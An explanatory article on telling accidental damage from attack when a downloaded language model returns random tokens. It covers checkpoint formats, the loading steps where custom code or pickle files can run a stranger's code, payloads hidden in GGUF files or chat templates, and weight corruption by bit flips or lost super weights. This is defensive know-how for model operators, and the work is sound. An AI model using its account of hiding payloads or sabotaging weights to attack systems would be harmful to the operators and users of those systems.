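# Model files that return random tokens: telling damage from attack

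## What is in a model checkpoint, and what happens when a server loads it?

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. Many developers publish their models as files that anyone can run, usually on the website of the company Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November. An operator, the person or organisation that runs a model for itself or for others, downloads one of these repositories, starts a server and sends a prompt. Sometimes the reply is noise, made up of pieces of words from several languages, stray punctuation and scraps of code, all unrelated to the prompt and to each other.

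A model may return random tokens for several reasons. The download may have damaged or omitted files. The files may be intact and the serving software faulty. Someone may have deliberately altered the model so that it fails. Or the "model" may be malware with no working network inside, in which case the random output is a side effect and the harm probably happened before the first reply. An operator can fix a bad download by fetching the files again, but malware may have compromised the machine. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what the files are and what a server does with them.

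### The parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is the set of saved files for a trained model. *Loading models*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library for Python, distinguishes a checkpoint from an architecture, which is the model's layers and the operations inside each layer. Many checkpoints can share one architecture.

Nearly all the bytes in a checkpoint are weights, the numbers the model learned in training. They are stored in arrays called tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number type. Developers usually split a large model's weights across several files, called shards, and add an index that maps each tensor name to its shard. In the guide's example, the index covers about 29 gigabytes in six shards. The first shard holds the table that turns input tokens into vectors, and the sixth holds the output layer. Losing a single file could therefore remove the output layer and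 leave the rest of the model intact.

The configuration is a short text file, `config.json` in most repositories. It records settings such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the activation function. The loader (the software that reads a checkpoint and builds the model in memory) follows these settings, so if one is wrong, the network performs the wrong calculations even when the weights are correct.

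The tokenizer converts text into integer ids and ids back into text. The network handles only the ids. If the tokenizer belongs to a different model, the reader sees gibberish even when the network chooses every id correctly.

Models meant for conversation also have a chat template, a small program in the templating language Jinja. Before each reply, the template turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, including the markers that show where one speaker stops and the next begins. Düzgün notes that repositories with PyTorch or safetensors weights keep the template in its own file or in the tokenizer's configuration, while GGUF stores it inside the model file.

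Some checkpoints also include code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a configuration file can describe a network built from standard layers, but not a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word positions. The developer has to supply Python files that define the new parts, or every user would have to rebuild them by hand. Transformers runs this code when the operator switches on `trust_remote_code`. Custom code is common. The study analysed around 45,000 repositories that contain it, across five hosting platforms, and its worked example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known and legitimate model. Python files in a repository are therefore a reason to look closer, but only weak evidence of an attack.

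### Three ways to store the weights

Older checkpoints from PyTorch, the framework in which developers build most of these models, use pickle, Python's own storage format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can import and call functions. Python's *pickle* page warns that a malicious file can execute arbitrary code while Python reads it, and advises: "Only unpickle data you trust." According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a checkpoint in the current layout is an uncompressed ZIP archive. One entry, `data.pkl`, describes the objects and is the part that can carry malicious code. A folder beside it holds the raw numbers, which are inert, and two small entries record the byte order and the version.

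Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted reader by default, set by `weights_only=True`. It rebuilds tensors and a short list of basic types, and refuses to import anything else. This blocks the easy route to code execution, but not every route. PyTorch says the reader does not protect against denial of service and that memory corruption might still be possible, and it still tells users on the *torch.load* reference page never to load data from an untrusted source. When the restricted reader rejects a file, the error message includes rerunning with the restriction off as one remedy, with a warning to do so only if the source is trusted. An operator in a hurry may overlook that warning.

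Safetensors was created to replace pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout as eight bytes for the length of the header, then the header, then the numbers. The header is plain JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end position. Nothing in the file is an instruction, so loading it can't run a stranger's code unless the software reading it has a bug. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution. The tensors must also fill the data section without gaps, which leaves no unused space to hide anything in. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

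Despite its name, the safetensors format does not guarantee that a model's weights are intact or that its repository is safe. According to the format's documentation, the library does not check tensor values, so a file may contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). A file of purely random numbers is also valid. The format covers only the weight files, so a repository can pair harmless safetensors weights with a malicious Python script.

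GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, puts everything into a single file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, describes the file's contents in order: a header with the format version and the number of tensors, a list of named settings, a table of each tensor's dimensions, number type and position, and the tensors' numbers. The settings include the architecture's name, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template. The file has no place for custom model code, and the specification leaves storing the computation graph to a future version, so the program that runs the model needs its own code for the architecture.

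Reading a GGUF file should therefore run nothing from the file, barring bugs. However, the chat template is a program that runs later, at each request. Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ process it with a limited interpreter that has no access to Python, which defeats the usual tricks for reaching the operating system. These runtimes also read only the byte ranges that the header points to and ignore whatever comes after the last tensor, so a GGUF file can carry an entire program there that does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

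### From download to first reply

The sequence below follows the Transformers library. Other servers differ in detail, but some use the same library, including vLLM, a widely used serving engine. In October 2026, a Transformers update broke vLLM's loading of custom model code, and a patch restored it, according to the release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

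1. The loader fetches the files from the hosting site or finds them in a local cache. Nothing from the repository runs yet. Unless the operator has pinned a revision, meaning one exact version of the repository, the files may differ from those that loaded last week.

2. The loader reads the configuration and works out which Python class represents the model. This step handles data only and should be harmless. It has failed at least once: GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers loaded one model type, LightGlue. A value in the repository's own `config.json` could switch custom code on after the operator had explicitly refused it. Version 5.5.0 fixed the flaw.

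3. If the class is in the repository and `trust_remote_code` is on, the loader imports the custom model code. **A stranger's code can run here.** Importing a Python file executes it, with all the privileges of the server process. The operator may not have made the choice personally, because a tool can make it for them. Hive Security, a security blog, gives the example of InstructLab, a training framework that had the option permanently switched on in one of its scripts.

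4. The loader builds the network from the class and the configuration and fills it with random weights. For large models it may build an empty skeleton instead and allocate memory as the real weights arrive. If the class came from the repository, its code runs in this step too.

5. The loader reads the tensors and copies each one into the slot that bears its name. **A stranger's code can run here if the weights are in pickle format** and the restricted reader is off or missing. Safetensors files give it no such opening.

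6. The loader moves the weights to the accelerator, usually one or more graphics processors. What does not fit goes to ordinary memory or to disk. The move itself only copies numbers.

7. A request arrives. The chat template assembles the text, the tokenizer turns it into ids, the network computes, and the server picks a token and repeats. **The template runs at every request, and so does any custom model code** that defines the network's layers.

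A GGUF runtime skips the third step and takes the configuration, tokenizer and tensors from the one file.

The order of these steps matters when a model returns random tokens, because custom model code must run before the loader reads any weights. Python cannot build a network from a class it has not imported, and Hugging Face describes loading weights as filling a model that already exists. A payload is code delivered with a model that acts against whoever loads or uses it. If the payload is in the custom code, it would run even if the weights were random numbers, only half downloaded, or missing.

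A failed load is therefore weak evidence that no malicious code ran. The process may stop with an error about a missing tensor several seconds after the payload has finished. Something similar can happen within a single step when loading a pickle file. Hive Security describes a case where the malicious instructions could execute before the load failed.

The fourth step can also go wrong without an attack. The network may start with random weights, so if a tensor is never loaded into its slot, the random numbers can remain there. A mismatch between the tensor names in the files and those the software expects is enough to cause this, if the loader continues despite it.

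### Logits, softmax and sampling

At each step of a reply the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The server converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator or the user sets. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6% at $T=1$, and 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3% at $T=2$. At $T=100$ all three are close to a third, so the logits have almost no effect on which token is chosen. A very high temperature can therefore make an undamaged model return nearly random tokens.

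The server then samples one token at random according to these probabilities. Many servers first discard the unlikely tokens. With `top_p` set to 0.95, the server keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and draws from that group. In the toy example at $T=1$, the leading token's probability is just under 95%, so the server keeps two tokens. These settings are ordinary. Mistral recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a `top_p` of 0.95 for Mistral Large 4, according to release notes reprinted by Releasebot. The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again.

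Softmax turns any finite logits into positive numbers that add up to one, even if the logits are meaningless. A network with garbage weights therefore still produces a valid probability distribution. The server samples from it and returns an otherwise normal response containing nonsense, with no error in the log. The `top_p` filter does little to help. If 100,000 tokens are equally likely, a `top_p` of 0.95 keeps 95,000 of them. Only NaN or infinite values are likely to stop the calculation, and even then the outcome depends on how the server handles them.

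### Two questions that sort the cases

The load sequence is a reason to check separately whether the output is broken and whether a payload is present. Output depends on the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer, the template and the software that runs them. A payload can sit in custom model code, in a pickle file or in a few added lines of a template, without changing the rest of the model. It can therefore be present or absent whether or not the output is broken.

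| | No payload | Payload present |
|---|---|---|
| **Output normal** | A working model | A working model that carries malware |
| **Output broken** | An accident, or sabotage | A decoy model, or a damaged model that also carries malware |

A decoy model is a repository that looks like a model but holds no useful weights and exists to deliver a payload. An operator who sees random tokens has most reason to fear this case. But a working model can just as easily carry a payload, and Düzgün found GGUF files in public circulation that do. Neither fluent answers nor random tokens alone can prove whether a model carries malware.

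Broken output without a payload can be accidental or deliberate. The accidental causes are a broken checkpoint, whose files someone damaged or left incomplete by mistake, and serving software that mishandles a sound checkpoint. The deliberate cause is a sabotaged model, whose weights or supporting files someone changed to spoil the output. Inspecting the bytes may not distinguish accident from sabotage, because a tensor of wrong numbers looks much the same whether a failing disk or an attacker produced it. An operator can use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, to check whether a file differs from the developer's original, but needs evidence about who handled the file and when to determine why it differs.

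## Why do damaged weights produce random tokens?

Softmax accepts any finite logits, so the effect of damage on a reply depends on how the damage changes the logits. If they all end up close together, the server samples from almost the whole vocabulary and returns random tokens. If one logit ends up far above the others, the server returns the same token over and over. Entropy and cross-entropy, two quantities from information theory, measure these outcomes.

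### Entropy, cross-entropy and a uniform guess

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $q_i$, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} q_i \ln q_i$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in units called nats. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. When all $V$ tokens are equally likely, each of the $V$ terms equals $\frac{1}{V}\ln V$, so the entropy is $\ln V$, the highest value possible.

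Cross-entropy brings in a real text. At each position it takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Lower cross-entropy is better. A model that gives every token the probability $1/V$ has a cross-entropy of $\ln V$ on any text, because every term is $-\ln(1/V) = \ln V$.

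One example is Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest language model in Alibaba's Qwen2 family. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from it lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss $L$ of $\ln 151{,}936 \approx 11.93$ nats. A trained model has a much lower loss. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) reports that a lightly compressed Qwen model of the same size had a perplexity ($e^L$) of 13.30 on Wikipedia articles and 17.87 on web text, or losses of about 2.59 and 2.88 nats. On the Wikipedia articles, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 13, compared with 1 in 151,936 for a uniform guess.

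A model's loss can also exceed $\ln V$. Suppose a damaged model gives the comma a probability of 99.9% at every step and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. The entropy is only 0.02 nats, but the loss is 18.8 nats on every token in the text that isn't a comma. Low entropy means only that the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, which may be the wrong ones.

### A network of random numbers

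In the extreme case of a failed load, no trained weights arrive and the network keeps only the random numbers it started with.

The Qwen2 configuration sets the spread of these starting values to 0.02. The documentation for MindNLP, a software library that supports the model, describes this setting as the standard deviation used to initialise all weight matrices. For each position in the text, the network in this model ends up with a hidden vector of 896 numbers. A normalisation step rescales these numbers so that their squares average 1. The output weights hold one row of 896 numbers for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

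Suppose the output weights are separate from the rest of the network, so that they are independent of the hidden vector $h$. Each product then has a variance of $0.02^2 h_k^2$, and the squares of $h$ add up to 896:

$$z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{896} w_{ik}h_k, \qquad \sigma = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

With a spread this small, no token has a high probability. A token whose logit is one standard deviation above the average is only 1.8 times as likely as an average one. The highest of the 151,936 logits should be about 2.7, so even the top token has a probability of roughly 1 in 12,000. If the logits are normally distributed, the entropy is about $\ln V - \sigma^2/2$, or 11.75 nats, and the cross-entropy on real text is about $\ln V + \sigma^2/2$, or 12.11 nats. The random network does slightly worse than a uniform guess because its small departures from uniformity are unrelated to the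 text.

Sampling from the damaged model is close to picking vocabulary entries at random. All the entries turn up about equally often, although an ordinary English reply would use very few of them.

An untrained network that produces near-uniform noise under sampling can produce repetitive output under greedy decoding, where the server always takes the token with the highest logit. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed thousands of random token sequences to untrained networks and recorded the top token each time. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token came top for up to 10.2% of the sequences, compared with the 0.002% expected from an even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000. Which token it was depended on the random seed. In small LLaMA-style networks, whose design is closer to Qwen2's, no token came top for more than 0.09%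 of the sequences.

### Why some models may repeat the last token

The real Qwen2-0.5B has no separate output weights. Its embedding table, which holds one vector per token, both turns input tokens into vectors and scores the possible next tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes this sharing as common practice. Sharing the table saves a small model a lot of space. The table holds 136 million numbers, and the rest of the network only about 300 million, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).

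Sharing breaks the assumption that the output weights are independent of the hidden vector. The last token of the text enters the network as its row of the table, and each layer adds its own result to a running total. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025),

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

where $F^i$ is the computation in layer $i$. If the layers add almost nothing, the vector that reaches the output still points in the direction of the last token's own row. The output step then compares it with every row in the table, including that one.

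With random rows of spread 0.02, the last token's row has a length of about 0.60 and the normalised hidden vector a length of about 29.9. The two vectors point in the same direction, so the token's logit is the product of their lengths, 17.9. The other logits have a spread of 0.60 around zero, so softmax gives the last token a probability of 99.7%. The server appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. On average, the run lasts for more than 300 copies before the server draws a different token, which then repeats in the same way.

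But the last token keeps its advantage only if the layers add little to its embedding. In a Qwen2-0.5B whose weights are all random numbers with a spread of 0.02, they probably add far too much. By a rough calculation, the first feed-forward layer (a part of the network that processes each position separately) adds entries with a spread of about 0.27 to an embedding whose entries have a spread of 0.02. After 24 such layers, the last token's advantage has shrunk to a fraction of one logit, and the output should again look like uniform noise.

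The model is more likely to echo the last token when the tensors that write each layer's result into the running total contain zeros, or when the software initializes them to very small values. At a temperature of 1, the last token keeps at least half the probability as long as the layers' combined contribution is a vector no longer than the token's embedding. Greedy decoding can keep echoing until that vector is more than six times as long as the embedding. Echoing is harder to predict with a trained embedding table, because its rows differ in length and a long row can score higher than the last token's row.

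### One wrong bit

Damage can be far smaller than a missing tensor. Many checkpoints store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale of the number and the mantissa fills in the detail:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

The closest bf16 value to 0.02 has $E = 121$ and $M = 36$, which gives 0.02002. Flipping a single bit can have any of these effects:

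| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.02014 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01001 |
| Sign bit | −0.02002 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about $1.1 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Highest exponent bit | about $6.8 \times 10^{36}$ |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about 0.00012, or 0.6%. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to $E$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. That bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, so one flip can make almost any of them enormous. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip raises $E$ to 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN.

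A huge but finite weight can make every token equally likely. If the weight belongs to a tensor that writes into the running total, one entry of the hidden vector grows to something like $10^{36}$. The next normalisation step squares that entry, and the square is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so it becomes infinite. Dividing by infinity then turns every entry of the normalised vector into zero. The oversized entry stays in the running total, so the final normalisation does the same. All the logits are then zero, and every token has a probability of exactly $1/V$. If the arithmetic produces an infinity earlier, the same step multiplies infinity by zero, which gives NaN. The outcome depends on where the weight is and how the software does the calculation.

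Across experiments, the damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters while the models ran. In one test, they flipped bits in the intermediate values of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as it answered yes-or-no questions. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced its accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flips in any other bit left it above 80%. These tests used float16, which has five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small number by 65,536 and turns 0.02 into about 1,300. The researchers also compared number formats and found bf16 the most vulnerable and quantised integers the most robust.

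### One wrong weight

A weight can matter far more than its size suggests. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. They compared the result with the original model and with a version that kept that weight but had 7,000 other unusually large weights set to zero, some of them larger than the one kept.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
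|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The abstract describes a rise in perplexity of three orders of magnitude, but for this model and text the rise is about 214-fold, which is still a drastic loss. Cross-entropy rises from 1.74 to 7.10 nats. A uniform guess over Llama's 32,000 tokens gives 10.37 nats, so the damaged model retains some information about which tokens are common, even though a reader would call its output gibberish.

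Losing the super weight skews the output toward very common words and punctuation, rather than making every token equally likely. The weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, in the tensor that writes the layer's result into the running total. It produces one exceptionally large value that persists through the later layers and lowers the probability of these common tokens. Without the weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of the comma rose about tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top token was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues put the large value back without restoring the weight, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

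A later study supports the finding, with limits. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose drastically in all of them. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised it from 13.09 to 47,951, and in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B it became infinite. These figures are probably per word, not per token, so they shouldn't be compared with $\ln V$. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights of the relevant kind had no effect. The researchers take this as evidence that not every model depends on super weights. But they didn't search those five models with the original method, which looks for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs, so the result is better evidence that size is a poor way to find super weights.

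Mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks (experts), may be sturdier. Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several such models in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic AI's company blog. Removing the candidate weights stopped Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text, but the other models still produced it. Qwen3-MoE's critical weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as pivotal. Wesel suspects that training methods that spread work evenly across experts prevent most of these models from relying on one weight, but did not test this explanation.

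### How much damage models tolerate

Most random errors do little harm. Huang and colleagues also flipped bits at random places in the stored weights of Phi-3.5-mini and tested it on 13 sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two in the same weight. Faults in the last three or four layers did the most harm, because later layers often absorb errors in earlier ones. Within a layer, the most vulnerable tensor was the kind that holds the super weights.

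An average over many faults can obscure the few that cause severe damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, in which about three bits in every 10,000 were wrong. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26. Replaying the faults from some of these failed trials one at a time revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone. The number of wrong bits is therefore a poor guide to the harm, and an attacker who knows which bits matter can cause a collapse with far fewer errors than random corruption usually would.

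Small errors in every weight can also be harmless. Developers routinely round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models of about 7 billion parameters and found that most remained stable with 4-bit weights, although one, Orca2-7B, deteriorated badly. Rounding the intermediate values as well is much riskier. *OffQ* (2026) lists a perplexity of 9.3 for the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Perplexity rose to 25,770 when GPTQ, a widely used method, reduced the weights, intermediate values and attention cache to 4 bits. That is a loss of 10.2 nats per token, most of the way to the loss from guessing uniformly. A method designed for this setting kept perplexity at 11.35 with the same number of bits.

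### What the output suggests about the damage

The kind of nonsense a model returns offers some clues to what went wrong:

| Output | What the logits look like | Damage that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of many languages and code, with no pattern | Nearly equal | Random output weights, mostly random layers, or a huge value that normalisation reduces to zeros |
| Loops of words or short phrases | A few tokens dominate, depending on the latest text | Partial damage, such as a lost super weight |
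| One symbol repeated | One token far ahead, or an exact tie under greedy decoding | Layers that add almost nothing in a model with shared embeddings, or logits that are all zero |
| An empty or very short reply | The token that ends the message scores too high | A lost super weight, as in Qwen3-MoE |
| An error, or invalid numbers in the log | NaN or infinity | An overflow, or a flipped exponent bit |
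| Fluent text with wrong answers | Mostly intact, with some tokens in the wrong order | A few flipped bits, or rounding that is slightly too harsh |
| No visible change | Almost the same as before | Errors in low mantissa bits or in weights with little influence |

These matches are loose, partly because the symptoms also depend on the sampling settings. Wesel got strings of asterisks, repeated digits and an endless "I..." from the damaged Qwen3-MoE at a temperature of 2.0, but at ordinary temperatures the same model often ended its message at once. Loops are even weaker evidence, since undamaged models sometimes produce them too. Under greedy decoding, a model whose choice depends only on the last few tokens must eventually loop, because it will repeat an earlier sequence and then continue in the same way.

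NaN spreads through a model's calculations because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so one NaN logit makes every probability NaN. Some software then stops with an error, but other software may return the same token at every step, which looks the same as the repeated symbol from a model with finite logits.

Fluent errors are the hardest to recognise as damage. Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after a fault, which a user could easily mistake for a quirk of the model. Test scores may not reveal the damage either. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that random bit flips do more harm on tasks that need complex reasoning. They caution in the abstract that a model can seem resilient when judged by accuracy,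 but not when its generated text is examined more closely.

Damage affects multiple-choice scores less than most other measures, because the model only has to rank the right option above a few others. After Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

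## How do models come to return nonsense by accident?

Loaders catch most accidental damage to a checkpoint before the model produces a reply. They check a file's structure and size before using it, and a download that stopped halfway usually fails those checks. Random tokens come from faults that these checks miss: a tensor with the right name and shape but the wrong numbers, a missing tensor that the loader replaces with random values, a chip that miscalculates, or serving software that mishandles an undamaged model.

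### Pointer files and interrupted downloads

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control system that handles very large files badly. An extension called Git LFS (Large File Storage) keeps each large file on a separate server and leaves a short text file, called a pointer, in its place. The pointer contains a version line and the real file's hash and size. On the page *git-large / model.safetensors*, a 135-byte pointer replaces 1.58 gigabytes of weights. Anyone who copies the repository with Git but has no working LFS installation gets the pointer instead of the weights, saved under the weight file's name.

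Loaders reject a pointer, but often with an error that doesn't identify the cause. The safetensors library reads a file's first eight bytes as the header length. In a pointer, those bytes spell "version" followed by a space, which is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ when read as a number. The library's source file *tensor.rs* limits the header to 100 million bytes, so loading fails with "header too large". In the Hugging Face discussion *HeaderTooLarge Error*, caiofelix reported this error after cloning a repository four times, and fixed it by downloading the weight files by hand.

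Python's pickle reader treats the first byte of a file as an instruction. No instruction has the code "v", so a file that starts with that letter fails with the error "invalid load key, 'v'". One user who got this error, in the PyTorch forum thread *Getting an error “UnpicklingError”*, had received 12 kilobytes instead of a 168-megabyte file. PyTorch's restricted reader may word the error differently. Turning off the restriction wouldn't help, because a pointer file contains no weights.

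Transformers sometimes detects that a repository was cloned without git-lfs. In *A quick question about loading pretrained weight*, iLOVE2D reports a message that begins "You seem to have cloned a repository without having git-lfs installed." GGUF files start with the letters GGUF, and llama.cpp won't load any file that doesn't.

Loaders can also catch most interrupted downloads, because a shortened file no longer matches its own table of contents. For safetensors the rule is exact. If the header is $n$ bytes long and the last tensor ends at position $e$ in the data, then

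$$\text{file size} = 8 + n + e$$

A safetensors file that is one byte too short or too long fails to load with the error "incomplete metadata, file not fully covered". If the download stopped inside the header, the error is "invalid header length". A PyTorch archive, like any ZIP file, has its table of contents at the end, so a copy that was cut short is missing it and PyTorch can't open the file. llama.cpp compares each tensor's position with the size of the GGUF file and reports the model as corrupted or incomplete if a tensor runs past the end.

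These checks can depend on settings. The repository *PyTorch mmap weights_only security PoC* contains a deliberately malformed PyTorch archive. PyTorch 2.12.1 rejected it in one mode because a record had the wrong size. The same version accepted the archive and loaded malformed values when memory mapping, an option that makes large files load faster, was on.

### Files that load with the wrong contents

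A file can be complete and still not fit the model. If it lacks a tensor the network needs, the outcome depends on the library. PyTorch's `load_state_dict` stops by default and lists the missing names. Transformers normally warns that the missing tensors are "newly initialized", fills them with starting values, which are random for most tensors, and continues. llama.cpp does not load a GGUF file that lacks a tensor its code requires.

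Transformers continues loading a model when weights are missing because they are sometimes missing by design. For example, a developer who turns a language model into a classifier adds an output layer that has no saved weights yet and needs random starting values for training. The warning is routine in that work, so an operator may have learned to ignore it. For a model that is supposed to be finished, the same warning can mean that a whole layer contains random values.

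If a conversion tool adds a prefix to every tensor name and the loader can't translate it, the network receives none of the trained weights, even though the file contains them all.

A missing shard usually causes an error, because the index lists a file that the loader can't find. Mixed shards are harder to catch, because developers who upload new weights often reuse the old file names, and two versions of a shard can have the same file name, tensor names and size. In *Multiple revision of the weights?*, a user's download log for a two-shard model lists at least three versions of the second shard and two of the first. A copy that combined shards from different versions would pass every check described so far. If the versions came from neighbouring points in one training run, the model might work almost normally. If they came from separate runs, the layers in one shard would have been trained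 to work with different layers from those in the other.

Converting a model from one format to another can introduce faults before anyone downloads it. In *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user noticed that one shard of a converted copy of GLM-5.2 was 16 bytes long instead of the usual 2.68 gigabytes. A reply showed that the 16 bytes were a valid safetensors file containing no tensors. The converter probably skipped all 852 tensors in the corresponding original shard, because they belonged to an extra layer that it handles separately, and then saved an empty file.

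That shard was probably harmless, but it shows that a matching hash rules out a bad download, not a mistake the developer made before publishing. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares local files with the hashes of the published ones, and the empty shard should pass because the published file is empty too.

Faulty quantisation can make a model's weights wrong while leaving the names, shapes and sizes of its tensors correct. In the original GLM-5.2 shard, 426 of the 852 tensors held weights in an 8-bit format and the other 426 held their scales. The network needs the product of weight and scale, so if a converter loses the scales or pairs them with the wrong tensors, every affected weight is wrong by some factor.

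| Fault | PyTorch (pickle) | Safetensors | GGUF in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer in place of weights | Refuses: "invalid load key, 'v'" | Refuses: "header too large" | Refuses |
| Download cut short | Usually refuses | Refuses: "incomplete metadata, file not fully covered" | Refuses |
| Missing or misnamed tensor | Transformers warns and continues | Transformers warns and continues | Refuses |
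| Shards from different versions, same shapes | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| Wrong numbers, right size | Loads | Loads | Loads |

### Hardware that miscalculates

A failing disk or memory chip can change the numbers in a file that arrived intact. Server memory usually has error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that show when stored data has changed. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that the common type of ECC corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but is ineffective against three or more. ECC also protects data only while it is stored, so if a processor makes a mistake while multiplying two numbers, the memory stores the wrong answer without detecting an error.

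Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result and reports no error. The main causes are manufacturing defects and ageing parts. Radiation can also flip bits, but it is a comparatively rare cause at ground level.

The problem became prominent with large training runs, which use thousands of chips for months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Of these, 419 were unexpected. Meta tied about 78% of those to hardware and attributed six to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both figures exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

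In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on the models themselves. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair ran the same training, with software that made every calculation repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in one type of attention calculation were wrong, but on most of the others the share was below 1 in 50,000.

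When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, although the weights slowly drifted apart. Fine-tuning an existing model, Mistral-7B, also went well except on one server, where the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a set of four-option reading questions. The finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model fine-tuned on a healthy server and 56.3% for the model before fine-tuning. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The same server produced normal models on two other tasks.

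A faulty chip can ruin a model's weights before the training software saves them. The broken checkpoint would still pass every file check, because the file would be well formed and its hash would match the published one.

Later work explains why most errors do so little. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into matrix multiplications while training small LLaMA-style models. Over 1,000 training steps, only flips in exponent bits, not sign or mantissa bits, had a measurable effect, and flips in the highest exponent bits produced NaN. Almost all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass, the part of training that computes changes to the weights. A server that only runs a finished model has no backward pass, so its errors can't accumulate in the weights, though they can spoil the reply in progress.

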